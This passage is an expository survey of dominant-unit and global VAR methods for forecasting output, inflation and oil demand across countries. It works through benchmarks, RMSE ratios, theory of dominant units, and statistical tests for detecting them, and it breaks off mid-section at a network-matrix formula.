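# Dominant-unit models for forecasting macroeconomic variables across countries

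## The forecasting problem and the benchmark to beat

A dominant unit is an economy whose shocks reach most other countries and do not average out across them. It can also be a single variable, such as the price of oil. Dominant-unit models use the recent history of one or a few such units to predict output, inflation or energy demand in every country of a group. Economies move together, so foreign data ought to help a forecast. But one large system in which every variable depends on every other needs far more observations than are available.

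*Forecasting Economic and Financial Variables with Global VARs* (Pesaran, Schuermann and Smith, 2008) sets up the problem of a forecaster at the end of 2003 who wants to predict output growth and inflation in many countries at once, for the next quarter and the next year. Its data form a country panel, meaning the same variables observed over time for many countries. The panel covers 33 countries, eight of which are merged into a single euro area, leaving 26 economies. All 26 have data on output and inflation. Other series have gaps, partly because some countries lacked developed capital markets. Only 19 economies have real equity prices, and only 12 have long-term interest rates. Short-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the oil price bring the total to 134 series.

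The horizon, h, is the time between the last available observation and the date being forecast. Pesaran and colleagues report horizons of one and four quarters. They estimate their models on the 100 quarters from 1979Q1 to 2003Q4, the estimation sample, and hold back the eight quarters from 2004Q1 to 2005Q4, the test sample. Their forecasts are out-of-sample because the quarter being forecast plays no part in choosing or estimating the model. They forecast recursively, using data through 2003Q4 to forecast 2004Q1, then adding the actual figure for 2004Q1 to the estimation data to forecast 2004Q2, and so on through 2005Q4.

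Economic relationships can break, so forecasters must decide how far back the estimation sample should reach. Estimates that use only data from after a break are unbiased but rest on few observations. Adding older data reduces their variance but introduces bias. An expanding window keeps every past observation, while a rolling window drops the oldest one as each new one arrives. In a dominant-unit model, the forecaster must also choose the dominant countries. If that choice draws on the test years, the test is no longer out-of-sample, even if the forecaster estimates the coefficients without them. *Forecasting Oil Consumption* (Ditzen, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by selecting countries and estimating equations on the first 70% of its years and forecasting the remaining 30%.

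### The random walk and the autoregression

The random walk treats next period's value as this period's value plus an unpredictable shock, so the forecast at every horizon is "no change":

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁, with forecast ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ

A variant with drift adds h times the average past change. The first-order autoregression, or AR(1), allows the series to return towards a normal level:

yₜ₊₁ = a + γyₜ + εₜ₊₁, with forecast ŷₜ₊₁ = a + γyₜ

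The forecaster estimates a and γ using only that country's past values of the variable being forecast. Longer autoregressions add more lags of the same series.

Suppose a country's inflation is at an annual rate of 5%, and a regression on past quarters gives a = 0.8 and γ = 0.6 (the numbers are invented). The forecast for next quarter is 0.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8%. Putting 3.8 back into the same formula gives 3.08% for the quarter after, then 2.65%, then 2.39%. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to the long-run level, which is 0.8 / (1 − 0.6) = 2%. The random walk forecast is 5% for all four quarters.

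Pesaran and colleagues call simple models such as the AR(1) "surprisingly hard to beat". An AR(1) has only two coefficients, which can be estimated fairly well from a hundred quarters of data, and a structural break has fewer relationships to disrupt than in a large model. But simple models cannot answer policy questions, such as how a jump in oil prices would affect output. Economists also build global models to answer those questions, so Pesaran and colleagues treat the forecast comparison as a reality check on the global models.

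The Bank of England's recent record illustrates how hard inflation is to forecast. In February 2022, when its latest inflation figure was 5.4%, the Bank forecast a peak of 7.1% in 2022Q2 and a fall to 5.5% by 2023Q1 (Pesaran and Smith, 2024, *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*). Inflation in 2023Q1 was 10.2%. The Bank, using a suite of models and its committee's judgement, missed by 4.7 percentage points; a forecast of no change would have missed by 4.8. The surge was global, and other central banks made similar errors. Foreign predictors could help because an autoregression fitted to British inflation reflects news from abroad only once that news has reached British prices.

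### Iterated and direct forecasts

The 2.39% in the example is an iterated forecast: the forecaster estimates a one-quarter model and runs it forward four times. A direct forecast needs a separate regression for each horizon, with the value h quarters ahead on the left-hand side:

yₜ₊ₕ = aₕ + ρₕyₜ + uₜ₊ₕ

With 100 quarters and h = 4, the regression has 96 pairs of observations. If the AR(1) with a = 0.8 and γ = 0.6 is correct, the estimates should be near a₄ = 1.74 and ρ₄ = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, and the forecast is again 2.39%. If the AR(1) is wrong, perhaps because inflation depends on its value a year ago as well as its value last quarter, the direct regression can arrive at other values, whereas the iterated forecast repeats the mistake at every step. This flexibility makes the direct estimates noisier.

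Theory mostly favoured the direct method, because no short autoregression is exactly right. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually had lower errors, by modest margins that grew with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, however, direct forecasts did better than iterated ones from short autoregressions, though not better than iterated ones with many lags. This exception matters because inflation is one of the two variables that forecasters of a country panel care about most. All of this evidence comes from US data and from models with one or two series.

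Foreign predictors change the calculation. Suppose the forecaster adds US growth to the equation for Korea. An iterated forecast of Korean growth two quarters ahead then needs a forecast of US growth one quarter ahead, which needs a US equation, which may need further variables. Pesaran and Smith explain that with very many potential predictors this is not feasible, and that forecasters therefore turn to direct regressions. The direct equation with a dominant unit is the benchmark plus one term:

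yₜ₊ₕ = aₕ + ρₕyₜ + βₕdₜ + uₜ₊ₕ

where dₜ is the latest value for the dominant unit. Ditzen and colleagues use this form, with lags chosen by a statistical criterion, and compare it with the same equation without the dominant units. Setting βₕ to zero gives back the autoregression, so any difference in accuracy comes from the dominant unit and from the cost of estimating its coefficient. A global vector autoregression (GVAR), which solves small models of all the countries together as one world model, has an equation for every variable and can iterate. One nuisance of direct forecasts is that for h above 1 successive errors overlap in time and so correlate with each other, which complicates both the choice of predictors and any test of accuracy.

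### The RMSE ratio

Forecasters usually grade a model by its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error over the test sample. The RMSE ratio is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the benchmark. The table continues the invented example through four test quarters, with one-quarter forecasts and a made-up rival model that uses foreign data.

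| Quarter | Actual inflation | AR(1) | Random walk | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.80 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.72 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| RMSE | | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

The rival's ratio to the autoregression is 0.41 / 0.55 = 0.74, so its error is about 25% lower. The random walk's ratio is 1.62. But squaring gives large errors a heavy weight, and the first quarter accounts for more than half of the autoregression's total squared error. Without that quarter, the rival's ratio rises to 0.85. Real test samples are often not much longer. Pesaran and colleagues have eight one-quarter forecasts per series, too few for a statistical test on a single country, so they pool the errors for each variable across countries.

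A ratio also depends on the model in its denominator. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the distribution of GDP growth in 18 countries and reports scores relative to an elaborate model built from regression trees. Four quarters ahead, its combined forecast scores 0.757, a gain of 24% over the tree model. A much plainer regression, fitted to each country separately on one lag of growth and five domestic variables, scores 0.796, so the combined forecast's gain over that regression is only about 5%. One quarter ahead, the combined forecast scores 0.925 and the plainer regression 1.034, a more convincing gain of about 11%. These gains are not measured against an autoregression, so they aren't comparable with the ratio of 0.74 in the example.

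### Why nobody estimates a plain model of the world

The textbook tool for forecasting several interdependent series is the vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. A VAR for the world economy has too many coefficients to estimate from the available data. With 134 variables and one lag, each equation has 134 lag coefficients and an intercept, but the 100 quarters from 1979Q1 to 2003Q4 leave only 99 usable observations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the past perfectly, and least squares gives no basis for choosing among them. With two lags, there are 268 lag coefficients per equation and nearly 36,000 in the whole system. *Theory and Practice of GVAR Modeling* (Chudik and Pesaran, 2014) notes that the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of variables.

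Longer samples have helped only a little. The standard quarterly dataset covered 178 quarters by 2023Q3, which makes it just possible to compute a one-lag VAR in 134 variables. But each equation has only 177 observations for 135 coefficients, so the estimates are mostly noise, and a two-lag VAR still cannot be computed.

Forecasters have found several ways out:

- Shrinkage keeps the large set of predictors but pulls their coefficients towards zero, or sets many of them exactly to zero, as in a Bayesian VAR or a LASSO regression (one that penalises the size of its coefficients).
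- Factor models replace the many series with a handful of estimated common influences, on the view that a few forces drive most of the co-movement.
- A GVAR gives each country a small model of its own, in which weighted averages of foreign variables, usually with trade shares as weights, stand in for the rest of the world.
- Dominant-unit models go further and let a few named economies or prices represent what matters abroad.

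In the two-lag GVAR specification that Pesaran and colleagues write out, an equation for a country with all six domestic variables has 24 coefficients on domestic and foreign variables, compared with 268 in the plain VAR. Chudik and Pesaran point out that a forecaster can also apply shrinkage inside a GVAR's country models, and they allow dominant variables to enter those models alongside the foreign averages. The model in *Sparsity-Induced Global Matrix Autoregressive Model with Auxiliary Network Data* (2025) combines trade weights with sparse coefficients, for five variables in ten countries.

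### The data most studies share

Most of this work uses the GVAR database. Mohaddes and Raissi (2024) document its latest release, the 2023 vintage, in *Compilation, Revision and Updating of the Global VAR (GVAR) Database, 1979Q2-2023Q3*. It covers 33 countries that together produce more than 90% of world GDP. Russia is absent, and Saudi Arabia and South Africa are the only countries from the Middle East and Africa. The six country variables are real GDP, inflation, short-term and long-term interest rates, the exchange rate against the dollar deflated by consumer prices, and real equity prices, though not every country has all six. The database also includes prices of oil, agricultural raw materials and metals. *Dominant Drivers of National Inflation* (Ditzen and Ravazzolo, 2022) used an earlier vintage to search for dominant units. The 2023 vintage is still in use, for example by Kobayashi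 and colleagues. *The Global Macro Database* (Müller, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides longer histories, but its data are annual, so they don't help forecast the next quarter.

Some of the series are less reliable than they appear. Mohaddes and Raissi mostly extend older vintages forward from 2013 with the growth rates of newer series. For India, they reconstruct GDP before 1996 from industrial production, so forecasts of Indian output in the 1980s are in effect forecasts of industrial production. Kobayashi and colleagues drop countries whose quarterly GDP is not directly available in the early years, which leaves 18. The 18 exclude China and the whole euro area but include India.

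The database's ready-made foreign averages use trade weights from 2014 to 2016, so a test that uses them to forecast 2005 relies on trade patterns that nobody could have known in 2004. China's weight is the clearest concern. Pesaran and colleagues computed their 2004 forecasts with average trade weights for 2001 to 2003 and moved the window forward a year for 2005. A forecaster can do the same with the current release, because it includes bilateral trade flows from 1980 to 2016 in a separate file.

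## When one economy can move all the others

A GVAR usually represents the rest of the world with weighted averages of foreign countries' variables. This works well if shocks to single countries mostly cancel out, as they often do. Suppose each country receives one independent shock a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 such shocks has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.20, and the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.10.

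If one country keeps a weight of 0.25 however many others join, and the rest share the remaining 0.75 equally, the variance of the average is the sum of the squared weights, 0.25² + 0.75²/(N − 1), where N is the number of countries. The standard deviation is 0.29 with 25 countries and 0.26 with 100. It never falls below 0.25, because the large country's own shock contributes that much. The true floor is probably higher. Chudik and Straub (2011), in *Size, Openness, and Macroeconomic Interdependence*, put the United States at about 30% of world output in 2004–2006 and the euro area at about 20%. Those two shares alone give a floor of √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36.

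Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, does the same calculation for firms. If the United States had a million firms of equal size, and each firm's output varied independently by 12% a year, these shocks would move GDP by only 0.012% a year. Measured fluctuations are around 1%, so economists usually attributed them to shocks that hit all firms at once. But firms differ greatly in size, and the sales of the top 100 average 29% of US GDP. The square root of the summed squared sales shares was 5.3% in 2008. Gabaix multiplies this by the 12% and gets 0.63% a year, about fifty times the figure for equal firms.

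Gabaix then measured the shocks directly, taking each large firm's growth minus the average growth of large firms and weighting it by the firm's sales relative to GDP. Summed over the top 100 firms, these shocks account for about a third of the variation in US output growth. Subtracting the average does not remove a common shock that hits some large firms harder than others, but the result held up under finer controls. The same problem arises with countries, because an American recession that spreads abroad may itself be a response to a global shock, such as a jump in oil prices.

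### A definition based on effects

A large weight in a total does not tell a forecaster whether a country's shocks reach the others. The formal definition therefore uses effects. Write each country's value as a combination of the others' values in the same period:

xᵢₜ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼₜ + uᵢₜ

Here bᵢⱼ is the effect of country j on country i, and uᵢₜ is country i's own shock. Ditzen and colleagues call country j dominant if its average absolute effect stays above zero as N grows:

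lim (1/N) Σᵢ |bᵢⱼ| > 0

For any other country, the sum of the effects stays bounded:

lim Σᵢ |bᵢⱼ| < ∞

The absolute values stop positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose a country moves every other country by 0.3. Its effects sum to 7.2 in a panel of 25 countries and 29.7 in a panel of 100, while their average stays close to 0.3. If a country instead moves only four neighbours by 0.5 each, the sum is 2 in either panel, and the average falls from 0.08 to 0.02. A sum that grows with the square root of N satisfies neither of the two conditions.

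The definition depends on what happens as the panel grows ever larger, but a forecaster has only one panel, often of 26 or 33 economies. In a panel of 25 countries, a regional power that moves six neighbours by 1.0 has the same average effect on the other 24 as a global power that moves all of them by 0.25. Only a larger panel, or a look at how many countries respond, can separate the two. Statistical tests for dominance have to distinguish them using a fixed set of estimated coefficients.

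A dominant economy can also keep cross-country averages fluctuating, however many countries they include. Chudik, Pesaran and Tosetti, in *Weak and Strong Cross Section Dependence and Estimation of Large Panels*, call countries weakly dependent if every average of them with granular weights converges to its expected value as the number of countries, N, grows. Weights are granular when no single country keeps a large share, as when each has a weight of 1/N. (Gabaix uses "granular" in almost the opposite sense, for an economy with a few very large units.) Dependence is strong when some such average keeps fluctuating. Suppose 100 countries each receive 0.3 times the American shock plus a shock of their own, and all the shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The countries' equally weighted average then has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32, and adding countries cannot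 bring it below 0.30. Although no country has a large weight, the American shock does not average out because it affects every country.

### Why the leader acts as a common factor

Chudik and Pesaran (2011), in *Infinite-dimensional VARs and factor models*, start from a VAR in which the number of variables, N, grows without limit. Each country's coefficients on a few neighbours can be any size, while its coefficients on all other countries shrink towards zero as N grows. If the countries are only weakly dependent, the combined influence of the non-neighbours vanishes, and the world model splits into separate country equations that a forecaster can estimate.

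A dominant country breaks this result, as Chudik and Pesaran explain in *Econometric Analysis of High Dimensional VARs Featuring a Dominant Unit* (2011), which a journal published in 2013. Let country 1 be the leader. A follower's equation is

xᵢₜ = φᵢᵢxᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + φᵢ₁x₁,ₜ₋₁ + Σⱼ φᵢⱼxⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + uᵢₜ

where the sum covers all the other countries and each of its coefficients is tiny, no larger than a constant divided by N. Suppose there are 100 of these other countries, each with a coefficient of 0.005, and each carries 0.3 times the leader's value plus a shock of its own with unit variance. Their own shocks nearly cancel, adding up to a term with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The leader's part does not cancel: it adds up to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 times the leader's value. With 400 countries and coefficients a quarter the size, the noise halves and the 0.15 stays. So a forecaster cannot simply drop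 the small countries, because together they carry news of the leader.

That news keeps circulating from quarter to quarter. Chudik and Pesaran show that for large N the follower's equation becomes

xᵢₜ = φᵢᵢxᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βᵢ₀x₁ₜ + βᵢ₁x₁,ₜ₋₁ + βᵢ₂x₁,ₜ₋₂ + … + eᵢₜ

with an approximation error that shrinks like 1/√N. The other countries have dropped out, leaving only the follower's own past and the leader's history. In their words, the dominant unit "acts as an observed dynamic common factor". The list of lags is infinite, but the coefficients decline geometrically, so a forecaster can cut it short. The theory lets the number of lags grow with the cube root of the sample length, which is between four and five for 100 quarters, though a growth rate does not settle the exact number.

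If the leader's shocks affect country i within the same period, the equation for country i includes the leader's same-period value. The equation should generally include the leader's value from the previous quarter even if the leader has no direct effect on country i, because the leader affects countries that in turn affect country i. A forecaster who omits the United States from a country's equation because the two barely trade may therefore be leaving out a useful predictor.

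The leader's equation is simpler. For large N, the leader's past values are enough to describe it, so a forecaster can use an ordinary autoregression. Chudik and Pesaran cannot recover the leader's true response to its own last value, because part of its apparent persistence is the effect of its own earlier shock coming back from other economies. Forecasting does not require separating that effect from the true response.

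A dominant economy and an unobserved common factor lead to almost the same equations. In both cases, each follower's outcome equals a multiple of a shared shock plus its own shock. The leader's equation differs. If the United States is dominant, the shared shock is the US shock, whereas if an unobserved factor drives every country, the United States responds to it like any other country and also has its own shock, which doesn't affect the others. When that shock is small, the two cases are hard to tell apart in the data. Ditzen and colleagues encounter two resulting problems. An omitted factor can make an ordinary country look dominant, and controlling for factors can absorb the effect of a country that is dominant.

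Chudik and Pesaran show that if the dominant country is the only source of strong dependence between countries, an average of all countries is a combination of the dominant country's present and past values when the number of countries is large. Under a technical condition, a forecaster can also recover the dominant country's values from the average and its lags. So a world average that forecasts as well as American data is not evidence for or against American dominance.

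### Dominance and size

Economists often treat a country as a small open economy, assuming that it is too small to affect the rest of the world and that a single weighted average can represent all its partners. Chudik and Straub asked when the second assumption holds. They built a model of N trading countries, each with its own central bank, and described trade by the share of each country's goods in every other country's consumption. A country is locally dominant if its share in at least one other country does not shrink to zero as N grows. It is globally dominant if its shares, summed over all countries, grow in proportion to N.

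If no country is dominant in either sense, each country's inflation and output depend only on its own shocks, much as diversification removes the risk of any single stock from a portfolio. This holds even for more open economies, provided that their trade is spread over many partners. Under local dominance, other countries' shocks matter too. If country A trades mostly with B, and B trades heavily with both A and C, shocks in C reach A even though A and C do not trade, so a model of A has to include all three countries.

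When one economy is globally dominant and the others are small, each small economy depends on its own shocks and the dominant economy's, generally even if the two don't trade directly. Chudik and Straub conclude that models of other countries should include American variables separately, alongside a trade-weighted average of the remaining countries' variables. A single trade-weighted average of all foreign variables is adequate only for the dominant economy. The small-open-economy assumption tends to suit large economies better than small ones, since large economies spread their trade across many partners while small ones often trade heavily with a big neighbour.

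Chudik and Straub's trade data cover 153 economies that produce 99% of world output. In these data, a country's size, its openness, the concentration of its trade and its share in other countries' trade are only loosely related. Openness explains almost none of the variation in trade concentration (an R² of 0.001). Canada and Mexico, for example, are open, but their trade is concentrated on the United States. The United States has a larger output than the euro area, but the euro area has a larger total share in other countries' trade. When Chudik and Straub simulated monetary shocks in a version of the model fitted to these data, American shocks mattered most in North and Central America, and euro-area shocks in Central and Eastern Europe. Shocks in either economy had only mild effects on the other. On trade alone, both look more regionally than globally dominant. But the model treats all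 countries' financial markets alike, so it probably understates American influence.

A unit does not have to be large to be dominant. The price of oil has no share of world output, yet it can affect every country. A large, closed economy, by contrast, could have a heavy weight in world totals but little effect on other countries.

Leaving out a dominant economy's direct effects can change a model's results a great deal. Chudik and Smith (2013), in *The GVAR Approach and the Dominance of the US Economy*, estimated two global models on 33 countries from 1979 to 2003. One represented the rest of the world in each country's model mainly through weighted averages and the oil price, while the other also included American variables directly. After a cut of 0.20 percentage points in the American short-term interest rate, the euro area's rate fell by 0.12 points within a year in the model with American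 variables, but by only 0.02 points in the model without them, where the response was statistically insignificant after the first quarter. Support for dominance was not uniform, however. Same-period American variables were significant in only about a quarter of the cases outside the United States, according to Chudik and Pesaran's survey. That is more than chance would produce, but it suggests that in most equations the averages already captured any same-period American news.

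### How fast dominance fades

The example at the start of this section fixed one country's weight at 0.25. Whether a weight stays large as the number of units grows depends on how unequal the units are in size. A convenient way to describe this inequality is a power law, in which the probability that a unit is larger than s is proportional to s^(−μ). The smaller the tail index μ, the more likely a few very large units are to account for much of the total.

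Ramachandran (2026), in *Inference with Granular Instruments in Large Panels*, derives how the share-weighted sum of individual shocks behaves as the number of units, N, grows. Economists use this sum to estimate how demand and supply respond to prices, for instance in the copper and oil markets. If μ is below 1, the sum does not shrink as N grows. If μ is between 1 and 2, it shrinks like N^(−(1−1/μ)). If μ is above 2, it shrinks like 1/√N, as fast as if all units were the same size. Moving from 25 units to 100 therefore cuts the sum by about 21% when μ is 1.2, by 37% when μ is 1.5 and by half when μ is above 2.

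A unit stays dominant as the panel grows without limit only if the index is below 1, so a unit that dominates a panel of 30 may not dominate a much larger one. But dominance can fade very slowly. Gabaix cites an estimate of 1.059 for American firms. At that value, a hundredfold increase in the number of firms would shrink the sum by roughly a quarter, compared with 90% if the firms were of similar size. No firm in such an economy stays dominant in the limit, but the largest firms matter at any size the economy could reach.

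Country panels differ from this theory because their countries are not random draws. The standard dataset already covers so much of world output that adding every missing country would cut the American share of the panel's output by less than a tenth. Changes over time may matter more to forecasters than changes in N. Imbs and Pauwels find that the world has become more granular, in Gabaix's sense, since 1995. They find the largest consequences in developed countries and attribute these mainly to trade. An estimation sample that begins in 1979 would include years from both before and after this change began.

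### Strong influence, small forecast gains

A country can move all the others and still be of little use for forecasting them. Take a leader x and a follower y:

xₜ = rxₜ₋₁ + vₜ

yₜ = 0.7xₜ + eₜ

The shocks v and e are independent white noise, so nobody can predict them, and each has a variance of 1. The coefficient r measures the leader's persistence. At the end of quarter t the forecaster knows xₜ, and the best forecast of the follower's next value is 0.7rxₜ. The forecast error is 0.7vₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁, which has a variance of 0.49 + 1 = 1.49.

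The benchmark is the follower's own AR(1). With r = 0.6, the leader's variance is 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56, so the follower's variance is 0.49 × 1.56 + 1 = 1.77. The covariance between successive values of y is 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46, so the AR(1) coefficient is 0.46/1.77 = 0.26 and the error variance is 1.65. The RMSE ratio is √(1.49/1.65) = 0.95, compared with 0.99 when r = 0.3.

The last column below changes one thing: the leader acts a quarter later, so that yₜ = 0.7xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

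| Leader's persistence r | Share of follower's variance due to leader | RMSE ratio, same-quarter effect | RMSE ratio, effect one quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the leader causes a third of the variation in the follower, but knowing the leader's past does not improve the forecast, because the shock reaches both countries in the same quarter and cannot be predicted from earlier figures. Same-period influence helps a forecast only if the leader is predictable, as in the lower rows. A delay helps much more, because the forecaster sees the shock before it reaches the follower. Publishing the leader's figures before the follower's would have the same effect.

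In the follower's equation above, a large βᵢ₀ makes a country dominant, but how well that country predicts others depends on the coefficients on its lagged values and on its persistence. A test for dominance based on same-period links can therefore correctly pick a country that adds little to a forecast.

The ratios in the table overstate how much the leader improves forecasts, because they assume that the forecaster knows the true coefficients. Estimating one more coefficient from 100 quarters of data raises the RMSE by about half a percent, which cancels roughly half of the gain at r = 0.3. A longer horizon reduces the gain more. With r = 0.6 and a same-quarter effect, the ratio for a forecast four quarters ahead is 0.998 even with known coefficients.

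## Finding the dominant economies in the data

A forecaster has to identify the dominant economy before building a model around it. Some researchers rely on judgement or trade statistics, while others test the economic series themselves. These tests differ mainly in how many time periods they need and in whether they can conclude that no economy is dominant.

### Judgement and trade weights

GVAR modellers commonly assume that the United States is the dominant economy. Konstantakis, Michaelides and colleagues, in *System Estimation of GVAR with Two Dominants and Network Theory*, call this an ad hoc choice based on economic intuition. The assumption requires no data, and a forecaster who makes it in advance cannot be using information from the test years. But it does not test whether another economy matters as much.

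A forecaster can instead rank countries by their importance in trade. Let wᵢⱼ be country j's share in country i's trade. Country j's column sum, also called its outdegree, is

dⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

A country that accounts for 20% of the trade of each of its 32 partners has a column sum of 6.4. The average column sum is always 1, because each country's trade shares add up to 1. Kapetanios, Pesaran and Reese (2019), in *Detection of Units with Pervasive Effects in Large Panel Data Models*, note that researchers can identify influential units this way when they have data on the links between units, such as input-output tables for industries.

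The ranking depends on how the forecaster groups countries. The euro area ranks above the United States in Chudik and Straub's trade data, but a panel that lists euro area members separately divides its total among them. A ranking also gives no cut-off between dominant and ordinary economies.

Konstantakis and colleagues use trade flows to estimate how many economies are dominant. They combine the trade weights with each country's output to get a matrix of flows between economies, compute its eigenvalues, and divide each one's absolute value by the largest. They take the number of dominant economies to be the number of these ratios above 0.40, a threshold from earlier work on systems of linked industries. They then rank countries by centrality in the trade network to identify the dominant ones. The simplest of their three centrality measures multiplies a country's number of trading partners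 by its share of all flows. Nearly every pair of large economies trades, so this measure comes close to a ranking by export volume. Finally, they estimate the global model with different sets of dominant economies and compare the fit, with a penalty for extra coefficients. A panel of 33 countries has 528 possible pairs, so this comparison is laborious unless the trade ranking has already shortened the list.

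Trade data cannot show that the oil price is dominant, because the oil price has no row or column in a trade matrix. They also omit influence that spreads through financial markets.

### Looking for a leader behind the common factor

A dominant unit acts as a common factor for all the other countries. In a 2016 paper on leaders and followers, Parker and Sul check whether an estimated common factor is one of the countries. They estimate the factors by principal components, which are weighted averages of all the series that account for as much of their joint variation as possible. This estimation works whether or not there are more series than periods. As Kapetanios and colleagues describe the method, Parker and Sul then replace one estimated factor with a candidate country's series. If the unexplained parts of the data show no common movement, the country can stand in for the factor and is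 a leader.

Testing many candidate economies makes false positives likely. With 33 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 82%. Parker and Sul use a rule of thumb to shorten the list of candidates. Kapetanios and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy.

Kapetanios and colleagues regress every country on the estimated factors and examine the residual variances. Suppose the leader's shocks have a variance of 1, and each follower equals 0.5 times the leader plus its own shock, also with a variance of 1. The average of 32 followers closely approximates the estimated factor. Regressing the leader on that average leaves a residual variance of 0.11, which falls to 0.04 with 100 followers. Regressing a follower on the same average leaves a residual variance of about 1. Kapetanios and colleagues classify a unit as pervasive, their word for dominant, if its residual variance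 is below a threshold that accounts for the number of units tested. Further tests check whether the unit affects almost all the others or only some of them.

The test by Kapetanios and colleagues needs no list of candidates, works with more series than periods, and can find that no unit is dominant. In their simulations it reliably reached that conclusion when it was true, and the share of false discoveries fell towards zero as the panels grew. They found no dominant economy in actual data on output growth and equity prices. But a panel of 33 countries is small for this purpose. A follower whose own shocks have a variance of 0.1 would leave a residual about as small as the leader's 0.11. They also warn that some units become influential mainly in a crisis, which a linear model handles poorly.

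### Column norms of the inverse covariance matrix

Brownlees and Mesters avoid estimating factors in *Detecting Granular Time Series in Large Panels* (2017 draft of an article published in 2021). They start from the concentration matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the series. An entry in this matrix is zero when two series are uncorrelated after controlling for all the others. Two followers of the same leader therefore have a zero entry, because the leader explains their co-movement, while the leader's column has a non-zero entry for every follower.

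Brownlees and Mesters measure a series' influence by its column norm, here the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose one leader moves 32 followers by 0.3 each, and all shocks are independent with a variance of 1. The leader's diagonal entry is 1 + 32 × 0.3² = 3.88, and its other entries are −0.3, so its norm is 4.2. Each follower's norm is 1.04. Sort the norms from largest to smallest, and write ‖K₍ₛ₎‖ for the norm in place s. The estimated number of dominant series is the place s at which the ratio

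‖K₍ₛ₎‖ / ‖K₍ₛ₊₁₎‖

is largest. In this case the first ratio is about 4.1 and all the others are 1, so the rule finds one dominant series.

Brownlees and Mesters prove that the rule works in large panels if the dominant series are strong enough. For a single leader and followers with equal, uncorrelated shocks, the square root of the sum of the leader's squared effects must exceed √2 (about 1.4) to guarantee that the rule ranks the series correctly, and about 5.7 to guarantee that it finds the right number of dominant series. In the example this value is 1.7, and reaching 5.7 would take 356 followers, more than there are countries. The rule can still give the right answer below these thresholds, as it did in the example, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The second threshold rises quickly when countries differ, from 5.7 to 141 if the followers' shock variances range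 from 1 to 5.

Squaring also favours strong regional effects over weak global ones. In the earlier 25-country example, the regional and global powers have the same average effect on the others, but with unit variances the regional power's column norm is 7.4 and the global power's is 2.8.

Kapetanios and colleagues point to two further limits. Inverting the covariance matrix requires more periods than series, and the ratio rule has to assume that at least one series is dominant, because some ratio is always the largest. The first limit is not a problem for inflation alone, with 33 countries and more than 160 quarters, but it becomes one when a forecaster also considers every country's output, interest rates and exchange rate as possible drivers. However, the method does not require the forecaster to know how many common factors there are.

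### When there are more series than periods

Ditzen and Ravazzolo kept the ratio rule but replaced the matrix inversion with a separate regression for each series. In 2026, Ditzen and colleagues extended the procedure to annual oil demand and added a second way of choosing predictors and more safeguards. Their 33 countries and ten variables give about 330 candidates, but the part of the sample they use for selection has only about 41 years of growth rates.

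The procedure first differences every series, because a trending series has no stable covariance with the others, and then standardises it. Standardising keeps the units of measurement from affecting which predictors survive the LASSO penalty. It also removes differences in size between countries, so a small economy can come out as dominant. Ditzen and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to series that contain zeros before taking logs, which can distort the data. If a country's nuclear power consumption rises from zero to 0.1 exajoules, its log jumps by about 16 in one year, and after standardising the series is little more than a spike in that year.

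Next comes a regression of each series on all the others in the same period. LASSO chooses the coefficients in row i by minimising

(1/T) Σₜ (xᵢₜ − Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼₜ)² + λᵢ Σⱼ ψᵢⱼ|bᵢⱼ|

The first term is the average squared residual. The second is a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, where λᵢ controls its overall strength and ψᵢⱼ its strength for each predictor. The "rigorous" LASSO uses a penalty derived from theory, which can allow for errors correlated over time. The "adaptive" LASSO puts a heavier penalty on predictors that had small coefficients in an initial regression, and λᵢ is chosen by a criterion such as the AIC or BIC, which trade off fit against the number of predictors. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain, so the researchers re-estimate them by ordinary least squares.

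OCMT (one covariate at a time, multiple testing) runs a simple regression of the target series on each candidate alone. It keeps the candidates whose p-values pass a threshold adjusted for the number of tests, then includes them all in one regression. The main risk is keeping a candidate that is correlated with the target only through a third series. Suppose B and C depend on A with coefficients 0.6 and 0.5, and all shocks have a variance of 1. B and C then have a correlation of 0.23. With 163 quarters, the expected t-statistic in a regression of B on C is about 3, enough for C to pass a test among four candidates even though it has no effect on B. The theory behind OCMT requires the number of such false signals to grow no faster than the square root of the number of periods. A true dominant unit makes that condition harder to meet because all its followers are correlated with one another.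 Adding common factors to each regression would help, but the factors could capture the dominant unit's influence, so Ditzen and colleagues leave them out of their main analysis.

When several candidates are highly correlated, LASSO tends to keep one of them, while OCMT's first stage keeps all that pass its test. Ditzen and colleagues therefore treat a country that both methods select as more likely to be truly dominant. Agreement rules out a quirk of one method, but a shared problem such as an omitted factor could still affect both because they use the same data.

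The estimated coefficients form a matrix B, with one row for each target and zeros on the diagonal. Ditzen and colleagues then compute the network matrix

κ = D(I − B)D

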